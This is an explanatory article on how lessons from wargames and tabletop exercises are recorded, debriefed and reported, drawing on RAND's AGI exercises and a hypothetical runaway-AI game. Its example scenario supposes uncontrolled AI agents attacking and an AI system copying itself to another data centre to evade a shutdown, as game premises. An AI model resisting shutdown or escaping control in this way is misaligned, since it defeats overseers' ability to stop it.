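# Extracting, recording and reporting lessons from strategic games

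## How a strategic game becomes a published claim

A strategic game is an exercise in which people play decision-makers in a scenario and see the consequences of their choices. The term covers wargames, which Prussian officers brought into military training in the 1820s, and tabletop exercises, which are mostly discussion, usually last a few hours and need little more than a scenario and a facilitator. Armed forces use such games to train officers and test plans. Companies, emergency services and humanitarian organisations play them too. Since the late 2010s researchers have also written games about advanced artificial intelligence, a field where many of the crises that worry governments have no precedent.

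Few of the people who cite a strategic game were present when it was played. Most have read its after-action report, a written account of the game's conduct and findings, usually by the people who ran it. A policy paper's claim about a game depends on notes, memories, a closing discussion and many choices about what mattered, and each of these can change what a reader concludes.

### One exercise, from briefing to report

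The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, runs a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which on one common definition means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The exercises have a very simple format, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes for a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

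Ten to sixteen people play for two hours without preparing beforehand. Each plays a member of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. The role-playing is light, so the Treasury player, for example, speaks for the Treasury's interests but doesn't imitate any actual secretary. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs. The game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody can yet attribute. The players ask questions, debate objectives and recommend a course of action. The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading. They then discuss again what to recommend.

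At the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back on their first recommendations. This is a short debrief, a structured discussion or questionnaire after play. Practitioners call the immediate, informal kind a "hot wash". Throughout the game, a notetaker who isn't playing writes down what the players discuss. RAND analysts who watched then review the notes from several runs, each a complete game with one group, and write the report. Robot Insurgency had four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues published their report in October of that year.

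RAND's Robot Insurgency lacks adjudication, the step in most games where someone decides the results of the players' moves. The methods in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) range from free adjudication, where umpires rely on professional judgement, to rigid adjudication, where rules and data settle the result. In Robot Insurgency, the organizers wrote the second turn before play began, and the procedure has no step for working out what the players' first recommendations would have caused. Rex Brynen, a McGill University professor whom the Ministry quotes, separates seminar games from scenario discussions in which actions have no consequences. By that test, the RAND exercise is a borderline case. Either way, the notes can show what players wanted to do and why, but not where those choices led.

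A game also has organizers, who design, facilitate and usually write it up, and a sponsor, who commissions or pays for it and receives the report. RAND started Robot Insurgency itself and paid for it from its own income and donations, so it was both organizer and sponsor. When the sponsor is separate, it may have a favourite answer. The Ministry describes how FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The players concluded that a different partner would suit the company better. FMC's head disliked this and kept demanding that they think again, so they replayed the game several times with different starting assumptions. The answer stayed the same and he eventually accepted it, but nothing in the procedure guaranteed that the team would hold out until he did.

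### From event to citation

Suppose, for example, that organizers run a game about a runaway AI system four times. In the second run, the player acting as interior minister refuses to sign an order shutting down data centres until somebody tells her which hospitals will go offline.

A notetaker writes, "Int. min. reluctant on shutdown, wants hospital info." The note omits the minister's tone and the fact that two colleagues had been pressing her for ten minutes. "Reluctant" is also the notetaker's interpretation, and she might say she was ready to sign within the hour. RAND makes interpretation part of the notetaker's job, which includes tracking both the needs that players state and those that the discussion implies. Organizers can limit omissions and distortions by deciding beforehand what to record. A data collection and management plan links each question the game should answer to the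 relevant data, and names who will record the data and when. The UK Ministry of Defence also recommends keeping a log of lessons that everyone can access during play, since people will have forgotten them by the end.

Next the analysts compare four sets of notes and derive a finding, a general statement about one or more runs, such as "Players hesitated to order shutdowns without knowing the side effects." If one group ordered the shutdown in five minutes, the finding leaves that group out. The analysts have also added a pattern by grouping moments they judged to be alike, and readers can't tell from the word "players" whether three whole groups hesitated or three talkative individuals did.

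Whoever writes the summary wants something an official can act on, so the public claim becomes "Governments need a register of which services depend on which data centres." That may be excellent advice, but no player said it; the writer inferred it from a player's hesitation. The summary also tends to leave out the game's design. Elizabeth Bartels, then a doctoral candidate at RAND's graduate school, complained in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that reports too often contain only the major findings. She wrote that the small circle of people who know the game can manage with that, but new readers find it hard to tell whether the results are credible. Some games also run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it or who attended, so outsiders can't tell whether the player who hesitated in the role of minister was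 a former minister or a graduate student.

Finally somebody else writes, "Wargames have shown that governments would be unable to shut down a rogue AI." This writer has left out the four runs and the hospitals, and has added the words "shown" and "unable".

Published citations can omit details that readers need to judge a claim about wargaming. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its students had replayed the war with Japan so often before it began that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except the kamikaze attacks. The Ministry's handbook reprints the remark to support its case for wargaming. Nimitz was speaking five years after the war, to the institution that had run the games. Readers cannot tell from his remark which games anticipated which events, or how many anticipated events that never happened.

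### Claims about play and claims about the world

Much of this slippage is hard to see because one sentence can have two meanings. Another line from the imaginary summary reads, "Faced with a rogue AI, ministers hesitate to shut down data centres." As a claim about play (what happened in the game), it means "In three of four runs, the players acting as ministers put off a shutdown order until the second turn." As a claim about the world (what would or should happen in reality), it means "In a real incident of this kind, ministers would put off a shutdown order."

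Good notes can settle the claim about play but not the claim about the world, which also depends on how closely the game resembled the situation it represented. *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) lists the usual gaps: players are often not the people who would make the real decisions, the scenario omits parts of the environment, and layers of bureaucracy are missing. Bartels treats a game's result as a hypothesis and asks what other evidence bears on it, such as an opponent's military doctrine, its past behaviour or the opinion of a wider group of experts. Advice is also a claim about the world, but it needs more support. Recommending that governments build a register, for example, requires some idea of what it would cost and what else the money could do.

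Strictly, the phrase "participants emphasized the need for" describes only what happened in play, but most readers will take it as evidence that the need is real. Smith and colleagues often move openly from describing play to drawing a conclusion from it, as when they write that the players' worry about further attacks "suggests a need for rapid analysis of cyberattacks". The word "suggests" shows that this is an inference, but it is easy to leave out.

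The Ministry holds that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and that lessons drawn from a single run may be false. Several games with different players or starting conditions allow firmer conclusions. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that is building an open archive of wargame data, sees the value of a game in the behaviour and choices that lead to its outcome. On that view, a report that gives only the outcome leaves out the useful part.

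### Bartels's four types of policy game

The conclusions a game can support also depend on what its designers built it to find out. In her 2020 dissertation, Bartels sorted policy games into four types. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains that the types differ in whether the game is meant for understanding a problem or for addressing it, and in whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage. The definitions below follow *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

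**System exploration** (understanding, early) draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop, so its findings are about what those experts think matters. RAND once tested a draft mathematical model of conflict in space by having experts play through a crisis. The players kept taking actions simply to signal their intentions, which the model did not include. The game revealed this missing factor but could not show how much weight it deserved.

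**Alternative conditions** (understanding, mature) compares play under different circumstances. Its findings are differences, so it needs runs under each condition, with as little else changed as possible. For example, Hogan and Brennen used software in which language models play the leaders of two invented countries, and ran each setting 20 times. War broke out in one run when both leaders had instructions to avoid it at all costs, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. They warn against trusting the raw frequencies and base their argument on the differences between settings. Games with human players can rarely be run sixty times.

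An **innovation** game, used early in addressing a problem, looks for options that break with current practice. One run is enough to produce a new idea, but no number of runs alone can prove that the idea works. From 1942, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit used games to devise tactics against U-boats, but these tactics remained unproven until escort ships had tried them.

**Evaluation** (addressing, mature) judges what players do against a standard, for instance whether a crisis team alerts every hospital within an hour. The verdict is only as good as the standard, which somebody has to set before play, and the record of whether the team met it.

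A report goes wrong when it takes from one type of game a finding that requires another type. Robot Insurgency examines which issues players try to resolve and which capabilities they wish they had, so it is an early-stage game, part system exploration and part innovation. It should produce a list of things worth investigating. Smith and colleagues accept this limit, so they put off judging which policies are best until they have run a scenario enough times to look for trends.

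### Teaching games, analytic games and three games about AI

All four types depend on somebody wanting the data, but many games exist to teach. In 1966 Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one main aim, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for decisions. That choice affects what gets recorded. A teaching game can succeed completely with nothing on paper, because its product is what the players learn. The facilitator is busy running the game and may have no notetaker. Close recording can even work against the purpose, since, as the Ministry warns, people who feel they are being assessed take fewer risks and learn less. Instructors may also steer events towards a training objective, so an outcome can reflect the lesson plan as much as the players. Organizers who later want findings from such a game have to rely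 on memory.

Intelligence Rising is the main AI example. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) conceived it after playing a small role-play about AI futures in 2017. Teams play governments and technology companies through two-year turns, and a game typically lasts about four hours. On its *Intelligence Rising* page, CSER describes the game as a training workshop, but it also aims to study how players think, and the organizers collect surveys and observations. The 2024 study of its lessons draws on 43 games, 17 of which have documentation forms.

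RAND's Day After AGI exercises are nearer the analytic end, with notetakers in the room and questions set in advance. Rich Girven, of the RAND team, has counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, while RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page lists hundreds of simulations. Individual reports cover far fewer runs. The Robot Insurgency report covers four, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), on an engineered pandemic, covers ten, with 119 participants.

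The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Players in its tabletop exercise act as governments, AI companies and AI systems, and the story follows from what they do. Outsiders know the exercise mainly through write-ups of particular sessions.

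## Deciding what to record and recording it

In the imaginary game about a runaway AI system, the notetaker wrote eight words about the interior minister's refusal to sign. Whether that is enough depends on what somebody will want to know months later, and a notetaker can't guess that. The organizers decide it before play, in a data collection and management plan.

The US Naval Postgraduate School builds its wargaming course around such plans. Its students design games for real sponsors, mostly in the armed forces, and Jeff Appleget counts 129 of these games in his teaching slides, *Basic Analytic Wargaming Course*. According to the school's course notes, *The Data Collection and Management Plan*, organizers start the plan after agreeing on the problem with the sponsor and before designing anything. The notes divide data into three kinds. Initiation data is what the players and any computer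 models need at the start, such as the scenario and the role descriptions. Feedback data is what players learn during the game about the results of their earlier decisions. Analysis data is what the organizers need afterwards to answer the sponsor. Organizers settle the analysis data first, then work out which scenario, players and rules would produce it.

In *Data Collection for Analysis*, Appleget and Cameron complain that American defence organizations too often bring in analysts to interpret a game that others have already built, which they call "a recipe for disaster". Many people would also start with a gripping story, invite players and see what turns up. But when organizers decide what to record before building the game, their expectations shape it before anybody has played it. That matters most for system exploration and innovation games, which are supposed to reveal things the organizers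 hadn't thought of.

### From a sponsor's question to a line in a log

Suppose a digital ministry sponsors the game and asks, "When would officials order an AI developer's data centre shut down?" No game can answer the question as worded, because "when" might mean how bad things have to get or how long officials take, and "officials" might mean a regulator or the whole cabinet. The question still passes the "Call Mom" test in the Naval Postgraduate School's 2020 version of the notes, which is whether the organizer's mother would understand the objective and why it matters.

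So the organizers divide the objective into issues, the issues into sub-issues, and so on until nothing is left to divide. Appleget calls what remains an essential question. (Older versions of the course call it an essential element of analysis.) He tells students to hunt through the sponsor's wording for "and", "or", commas and slashes, since each of them may join two questions that need different data. Below the essential question come measures, which are the things that would answer it, and data elements, the individual facts that somebody has to write down. One branch of the example might look like this:

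| Level | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Sponsor's objective | Learn when officials would order an AI developer's data centre shut down |
| Issue | What do officials want to know before they order a shutdown, and who do they expect to tell them? |
| Sub-issue | What do officials want to know before they order a shutdown? |
| Essential question | Do officials delay the order because they lack information about its side effects? |
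| Measures | Minutes from the first proposal to the signed order; number of requests for information about side effects in that time |
| Data elements | Time of the proposal and who made it; time, speaker and wording of each request; time and content of each reply; time and text of the order |
| Who records | A notetaker in the cabinet room (proposals and requests); the control team, meaning the organizers who run the game's world (replies); the ministers themselves, on a timed order form |
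| When | Turns 1 and 2, from the moment the ministers learn that the AI system is copying itself |

Writing out the plan shows that neither measure can establish the "because" in the essential question. A long delay with many requests could mean that ministers needed the information or that one of them was stalling. The organizers therefore need another data element, the minister's own reason, and somebody has to ask her for it at the end of the turn.

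The plan is usually a spreadsheet, and the columns on the right matter as much as those on the left. One column holds the part of the scenario where the question comes up. Players can't consider side effects unless the data centre serves somebody, so the organizers decide that it runs the patient records of two hospitals. Another column lists the players needed, here someone responsible for public services. A third holds questions the organizers have had to ask outsiders, such as how long a site of this size takes to power down safely. If the grid operator never replies, the organizers make an assumption and enter it in the same row, so they can later see which answer depends on it. Appleget and Cameron advise keeping a complete record of such assumptions, because they affect outcomes almost as much as the players' decisions do.

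The school also offers a test of whether the data will be enough. The organizers draft an answer to the essential question and see how uncertain it is. If it is very uncertain, they look for another method or tell the sponsor that the game hasn't resolved the issue.

### One moment in two records

With the plan in place, the notetaker in the second run has a log to fill in. This is the entry for the moment that produced "Int. min. reluctant on shutdown, wants hospital info":

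| Field | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Run and turn | Run 2, turn 1 |
| 14:07 | Prime minister proposes cutting power to the developer's northern site |
| 14:07 to 14:17 | Defence and digital ministers press the interior minister to sign |
| 14:17 | Interior minister: "I'll sign when someone tells me which hospitals go offline" |
| What control had told the ministers | The AI system is copying itself inside the site. Nothing about hospitals |
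| True state | The site runs the patient records of two hospitals |
| Result | Turn 1 ends at 14:30 with no order. Control sends the hospital list at 14:41, in turn 2. Interior minister signs at 14:44 |
| Notetaker's interpretation | Accepts the shutdown in principle, doesn't want to answer for the consequences |

The last field keeps the notetaker's reading of the minister apart from her words. The difference between the two records shows up when somebody comes back to them with a question:

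| Later question | Free-form note | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Did a minister ask about side effects? | Yes | Yes |
| How long did the order wait? | No answer | 37 minutes |
| Did she oppose the shutdown itself? | Unclear | Probably not, going by her words |
| Did the whole group hesitate? | Unclear | No, three colleagues wanted to go ahead |
| Could the ministers have known about the hospitals? | No answer | Only if control had told them sooner |
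| Did something happen that nobody had planned for? | Perhaps | Only if it fits a field |

In the last row, the free-form note has the advantage. Suppose the prime minister was reading a message from the developer's chief executive for those ten minutes and had stopped chairing the meeting. An observer with a blank page might well write that down, but one who is filling in times and names could miss it, and it may be why the order stalled. A log needs a column for anything else the notetaker sees, and somebody needs time to fill it in. Appleget and Cameron similarly point out that nobody can apply the whole plan rigidly, because players' decisions are supposed to change the course of the game.

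The log entry also has limits, because it covers one minister in one run. She signed three minutes after the list arrived, which fits the idea that she was waiting for information. With the log, the organizers can also compare the same fields across all four runs and count whether three groups or three individuals hesitated.

### The true state and what each side knew

The log has separate fields for the true state of the game and for what control had told the ministers. Many records keep only one of these. The Naval Postgraduate School's notes use a game about new military sensors to explain why both are needed. Reports of damage to an enemy are often late and wrong in real fighting, so the organizers may give each side only what its sensors would have picked up. At the end of the turn, the analysts need to know where every unit really was and what each commander had heard. Otherwise they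 can't tell whether a commander made a bad decision or a sensible one based on bad information.

In the AI game, the gap can change the finding. Suppose the system copied itself to a second data centre at 13:50, and control told the players acting as the developer but not the ministers. When the ministers cut power to the northern site at 14:44, the system survives. An analyst who has only the true state will conclude that the ministers chose a useless measure. One who has only the ministers' briefing will see a reasonable decision and no explanation for its failure. An analyst who has both, plus a record of what the developer knew, can see that the developer knew about the copy for 54 minutes and didn't tell the ministers. This finding is about disclosure and would lead to quite different advice.

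Players can also believe something different from what control told them, perhaps because they missed a sentence in a briefing or trusted a rumour from another team. The 2020 notes say analysts should record such misperceptions even though the players don't know they have them, and comments from observers are one way to do it. Assumptions that everybody shares are much harder to catch. The Naval Postgraduate School warned in 2017 that players bring myths and biases from long before the game, and that the people collecting data may be just as oblivious to them. If the players and the notetaker all take it for granted that one signature can switch off a data centre, nobody will write that assumption down.

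Software can keep the separate records automatically, but in an in-person game someone has to keep them by hand. Snow Globe, the program in which Hogan and Brennen had language models play national leaders, stores the game as an ordered list of text entries. It can give each side its own incomplete copy, which records exactly what that side had seen when it moved.

In many discussion games the facilitator decides what happens next. According to the 2017 notes, the record should include the reasons for each ruling. If the facilitator rules that a shutdown fails, a reader needs to know whether it failed because the players acted late or because the facilitator believes that shutdowns don't work.

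### What each instrument catches and misses

JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre in Germany, says a game's most important data are the decisions people make and the reasoning behind them. Decisions are fairly easy to record, but reasoning mostly happens in conversation or in people's heads. Recording instruments differ mainly in how much of that reasoning they capture.

Games are usually recorded by a notetaker, and many small games, including RAND's, use no other method. Appleget and Cameron say the smallest workable team is a facilitator and a scribe, because one person doing both jobs may do neither well. A good notetaker can notice that a player has gone quiet or that two teams are avoiding each other. But nobody can write as fast as people talk, and one person can follow only one conversation at a time, so when players split into pairs during a break, most of what they say goes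 unrecorded.

Structured forms, such as Intelligence Rising's documentation form, make runs comparable because every notetaker answers the same questions. But they miss whatever their designer didn't foresee, and notetakers stop listening for a moment while they look for the right box.

Short questionnaires between turns record the views of people who go unheard in the discussion, such as a junior official who disagreed but kept quiet. They also record players' reasons before anyone knows how the decision turned out, which a questionnaire after play can't do. The Naval Postgraduate School suggests handing them out while players wait for the results of a turn, and warns against wearing people out with "mind-numbing requirements". The questions can also bias later play. If a questionnaire asks ministers in turn 1 whether they are worried about side effects, more of them will probably raise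 side effects in turn 2.

Written orders are exact and take little extra work to record, because players fill in a planning sheet or an order form anyway and the organizers only have to collect it. But the sheet holds the decision and little else. The interior minister's 37 minutes of holding out would appear only as a form signed at 14:44, and a proposal that the ministers discussed and dropped would not appear at all.

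An audio recording captures the players' exact words, hesitations and interruptions. It doesn't show who was pointing at the map, and when ten people are being recorded it can be hard to tell who is speaking. A four-hour game in three rooms also produces twelve hours of audio that somebody has to listen to. Some players will be less frank with a microphone on the table, and serving officials may refuse to have one there.

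Digital platforms automatically log messages, moves and times, but not what happens outside them, such as two players whispering to each other. A platform also changes the game, because people put things differently when they type.

Because the instruments have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them. Clancy, Gawrys and colleagues (2024), in *Blind Modeling the Peace Game*, tried this on a two-day exercise in which 30 American officials play an embassy team handling crises in a fictional African country. Four observers who had never seen the game attended: a system scientist, a geographer working as an ethnographer, and two interns. They took timestamped notes, drew a diagram of who interacted with whom, and charted nine features of play over time, including teamwork, energy and stress. Afterwards they added data from other observers, the organizers and the computer system that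 carries the game's messages.

One of their charts tracks whether the players saw their situation as simple, complicated or complex. The players' sense of complexity grew early in the day and faded towards the end, which Clancy and colleagues put down to fatigue. That may be right, but the observer who made the ratings had sat through the same long day, and a tired observer might also pick up fewer signs of complex thinking. Comparing these ratings with ones somebody made from a recording the next morning would have helped to separate the two explanations.

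### Checking the record during play

Most recording failures are mundane. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Analyze and Report Phase* (2020) lists observers in the wrong place at the wrong time, illegible handwriting, vague wording, crashed software and broken audio equipment. Almost all of these are easy to fix on the day but can't be fixed a week later, so the school wants someone to review the data while the game is still running. The review need only be thorough enough to catch problems such as a notetaker who has stopped writing down times.

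A second check is for items in the plan that are still missing. Games tend to run late, and the organizers may have to stop before the last turn. A disciplined team tracks the missing items during play and changes the game so that the most important ones come up before people leave. Interviews and surveys can fill some of the remaining gaps, though a minister's later account of why she hesitated is a different kind of data from a note made at the time.

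Changing the game to obtain data can make a prompted idea look like the players' own, and reports seldom mention this. Suppose that nobody has suggested a shutdown by the middle of turn 1. The plan requires the issue to arise, so the facilitator hands the prime minister a memo recommending one. The organizers may later report, "In all four runs, ministers considered shutting down the data centre." That is true, but in one run they considered it because of the memo. The log should mark every such prompt and its time, so that an analyst can separate the ideas players had themselves from their responses to prompts. The organizers could instead accept that the run yields no evidence on the issue, which the 2020 notes also allow. If the question is when officials would think of a shutdown, the fact that the players never raised it is itself a result.

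Organizers can find many of these problems before the real game. *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* sets out the method of the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, a UK military centre that opened in 2024. In this method, designers and analysts test the data plan in a series of playtests, just as they test the rules. The hub also separates findings, which have been through the planned analysis, from what it calls first impressions, which are unverified observations from an initial look at the raw data. Labelling first impressions matters because a sponsor who hears one may repeat it long before the analysis confirms or contradicts it.

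### Agreement between notetakers

None of these checks shows whether another notetaker would have produced the same record. Finding out requires comparing the records of two people who logged the same session independently.

Suppose two notetakers go through the same 50 remarks and mark each one that asks for information about side effects. Both mark 10 and both leave 30 unmarked, so they agree on 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most remarks aren't requests. The first notetaker marked 16 remarks and the second 14, and at those rates two people marking at random would agree on about 58 per cent.

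Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far the notetakers got beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The notetakers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their similar totals of 16 and 14 requests hide disagreement about ten remarks.

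Perhaps one of the ten disputed remarks was "What happens to the neighbourhood?", which the first notetaker took as a question about side effects and the second as a question about evacuation. The organizers can use such disagreements to write a clearer definition, then have both notetakers mark the remarks again and use the new definition in the next run.

Game reports could include a figure for observer agreement with little extra work, but Clancy and colleagues, who had four observers in the room, don't give one. A high kappa wouldn't prove that a record is right, because two notetakers with the same training and the same form can make the same mistake, and both can miss a whispered conversation in the corridor.

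### Machine transcripts and summaries

Speech recognition and language models seem to solve several of these problems. Software can transcribe twelve hours of audio overnight, and a model can then search the transcript for every request about side effects. For a series with dozens of runs, this would allow comparisons that no team of notetakers has time to make.

Most published work on language models in wargames is about models that play or umpire, and much less is about models that keep the record. The closest is Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe, which can answer users' questions about a finished game from its stored history. Their example questions range from "Was a lawyer consulted at any point?" to "What lesson can we learn from this scenario?" Anyone can check the answer to the first against the history, but the answer to the second is an interpretation, and readers may mistake it for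 part of the record if it is fluently written.

When Snow Globe's umpiring model combined the players' plans into an account of what happened next, one of its most common errors was inventing plans the players had never made, which would be serious in a summary of human play. Hogan and Brennen published this in 2024, and the small model they recommended runs on a gaming laptop, so the frequency of the error then is no guide to current models. It is still worth checking for, because an invented plan reads just like a real one. An article in War on the Rocks describes other weaknesses in models that play wargames, which would also matter in a notetaker. The models make things up, particularly over long stretches of text, sound confident regardless, and change their output in response to small changes in how a request is phrased.

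Errors can enter during both transcription and summarising. Transcription software may mishear a word, credit a remark to the wrong person or lose one of two people talking at once. In the cabinet room, "we should shut it down" and "we shouldn't shut it down" differ by one weak syllable, and if the software credits the defence minister's remark to the interior minister, the record shows the wrong person hesitating. A model might then summarise the scene as "Ministers agreed to shut down the site once they had information on hospital impacts." Every part of that has some basis in the transcript, but it leaves out the disagreement and presents one minister's condition as the cabinet's policy. A human summariser could write the same sentence, but one who was in the room might remember the argument.

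The War on the Rocks article points out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running the summary several times and keeping what recurs doesn't remove them. High agreement between copies doesn't rule out a shared bias either, since two copies might reach a kappa of 0.95 and still both tend to read questions as objections. Comparing the model's labels with those of a person who marks a sample of the same remarks is more informative. It is also fairer, because the alternative to a machine record is usually a tired person's notes, not a perfect account.

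Confidentiality is another obstacle, because officials who dislike being recorded will object more if the recording goes to an outside company. For this reason, Hogan and Brennen built their program so that it can run entirely on a local machine.

Organizers who do use these tools can make the output checkable by marking each sentence of a summary with the time of the passage it came from, and by recording the model's name, its version and the exact request in the file. They also need to keep the recording, because without it nobody can check whether the minister set a condition or the model added it.

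## Debriefs and what players say after the game

Even a perfect recording of a game misses what the players thought but didn't say. Organizers have to ask them, and most do so in the debrief, when the game is over and players are getting ready to leave.

The US Army has used debriefs for decades to improve performance, and research still treats them mainly as a form of training. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) defines a debrief as a discussion of specific events, meant for improvement and not for appraisal or punishment, in which participants work things out for themselves and draw on more than one source, such as several team members or one person and a video. A coach who tells a player what she did wrong is therefore giving feedback, which doesn't count as a debrief.

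The most common form of debrief in strategic games is the hot wash. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* suggests using it to discuss what the players learned about the game's objectives, what needs further analysis and how well the game worked. The sponsor often attends. A structured debrief covers similar topics, but the organizers set the questions and their order beforehand and collect some of the answers in writing.

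The phrase "after-action review" can be confusing because it refers to two kinds of meeting. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli use it as another name for a debrief with participants. Markley's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (2015) uses it for a meeting that the US Army War College's organizers hold among themselves, within a couple of working days, to discuss how they ran the game. Readers of a report that attributes a lesson to "the after-action review" need to know whether players took part.

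### Teaching the players and learning from them

A debrief helps players learn from what they did and gives analysts testimony that no notetaker could have collected during play. Some practices serve both purposes. Promising players that nobody is judging them, for instance, helps them learn and makes their testimony more candid.

Teaching players and collecting evidence conflict when somebody has to say what the lesson was. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, has the team leader end the debrief by summarizing the lessons and setting goals. That makes sense for hospital staff who will be treating patients together the next day. Suppose the facilitator of the runaway AI game does the same and says, "So we've seen that governments need a register of which services depend on which data centres." Ten tired people nod, and the notetaker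 writes, "Players agreed that a register is needed." This may have taught the players very well, but the note records only their assent to something the facilitator said, and the analysts may later count it as a view the players reached themselves.

Facilitators can also influence players' answers without stating a conclusion. The question "What would have helped you decide faster?" presupposes that the ministers were too slow. Spending twenty minutes on the shutdown and two on the developer's silence suggests to players that the shutdown mattered more. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns facilitators against steering players' decisions during play, and the same restraint is useful in the debrief until players have finished answering.

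The simplest solution is to collect the evidence before teaching the lesson, because players who have heard the lesson can't go back to what they would have said without it.

### A sequence for the debrief

Say the organizers have 50 minutes. They begin with ten minutes of private writing, before anyone discusses the game or the control team reveals anything the players didn't know. Each player answers a few questions, such as which decision mattered most, what they believed when they made it, and how likely they thought it was that a shutdown would work.

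Hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was predictable all along, can distort what players say in a debrief. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some also read how it ended, with different groups given different endings. People who had read an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't read one. When he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. A facilitator therefore can't remove the bias by asking players to forget how the game turned out.

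Players who write their answers privately are also less swayed by one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people matched the lengths of lines after several of Asch's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer aloud. They went along with it in about a third of the trials, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. The group's influence is probably stronger on matters of opinion, such as whether ministers waited too long, than it was on Asch's task, which had an obvious correct answer.

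Rank adds to the pressure. In 1954 E. Paul Torrance gave US bomber crews problems that had a correct solution. Crews were less likely to adopt it when the gunner proposed it than when the pilot did. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends a written exit survey because forceful players crowd out quiet ones and native speakers can dominate a multinational team. But it lists the survey after the hot wash, when quiet players have already heard what the general thinks, so at least a few questions should come before the discussion. The forms also shouldn't carry names if the general will read them.

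Next the group reconstructs events. The facilitator asks what happened and in what order, using only the log to correct mistakes. Each team describes what it could see at the time, while the control team still withholds the true state of the game. Players usually want to know immediately who was right, but the facilitator has to postpone that question, because without an agreed sequence people explain different events, or events that never happened.

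The debrief then covers the reasons for each key decision, one at a time. "What did you know at 14:17?" works better than "Why did you delay?", which sounds like an accusation and invites a defence. The person who made the decision should explain it before anyone else interprets it, and junior players should speak before senior ones.

After a player gives a reason for a decision, the facilitator asks what else they considered and why they rejected it. The answer may be the only record of options that never reached an order form. But players can easily misremember an idea that came up ten minutes ago in the debrief as one they considered during the game. Asking when the player thought of the option and whether they mentioned it to anyone helps analysts look for evidence of it in the log.

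Players judge the scenario's realism after they have explained their decisions, because a player who has called it silly can use that to excuse every decision. The useful question is whether an unrealistic feature changed what somebody did. The interior minister might say that a real minister's office would have phoned the hospitals and had an answer in five minutes. If she is right, the control team caused part of her 37-minute delay by sending the list slowly. An average realism score of four out of five would not show this.

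The facilitator ends the discussion by reading out a provisional account of the game and asking players what is wrong with it. Using the written answers, the facilitator can say that three people thought the delay was right without naming them. Asch found that people conformed far less when even one other person broke with the majority, so hearing about three anonymous answers may encourage a fourth player to speak up. The sponsor should ideally stay away until this is over. The control team can then reveal the true state of the game, and the facilitator can teach.

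The written forms can also preserve a record of what players said. Markley explains that analysts at the Army War College make audio recordings of most games, but if a game ran under a rule of non-attribution, they destroy the recordings once the results are out. After that, nobody can check what the report attributes to the players unless the organizers kept the unsigned forms.

Carefully ordering the questions in a debrief can't help if the players already saw the outcome during play, as they usually do in games with several turns. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that after-action reviews can also take place during a game. A pause after turn 1, like a questionnaire between turns, lets players give their reasons before they see the consequences. But if the facilitator gives advice during the pause, turn 2 will partly reflect how well the players followed it.

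### Explaining a move after seeing how it turned out

Suppose the organizers of the runaway AI game debrief the players in the wrong order. They first tell the ministers about the copy in the second data centre, which meant that cutting power to the northern site could never have worked, and then ask the interior minister why she held out. She says, "I suspected it had already got out, and I wasn't going to cut off two hospitals for nothing."

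The log gives reasons to doubt this. She had asked for the list of affected hospitals and signed three minutes after it arrived. If she had thought the shutdown was useless, the list should have made her less willing to sign.

A player who misremembers in a debrief what she expected may still be sincere. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) describes how Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, people tended to remember giving higher figures than they had to events they believed had happened.

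Several parts of her testimony are still usable:

- Her present opinion that a shutdown was pointless is good evidence of what she thinks now that she has seen everything. It isn't evidence of what she thought at 14:17.
- Any checkable fact can be followed up. If she says the digital minister warned her about copying during the break, an analyst can ask the digital minister separately. A confirmed warning would make her suspicion much more believable.
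- An admission that she hadn't thought about copying at all would deserve more trust than the claim that she had. Hindsight pushes people towards having known, so this testimony would run against the bias.
- "I'd have signed at once if I'd had the list" is a guess about a situation that never arose. The organizers can test it by handing over the list at the start of another run.

The best evidence is a reason she wrote at the end of turn 1, before the revelation. If she wrote "nobody can tell me what else goes off", the report can give both that and her later explanation, with their times, so readers can compare them. If she didn't write a reason at that point, the report should state that she gave her explanation after learning the outcome.

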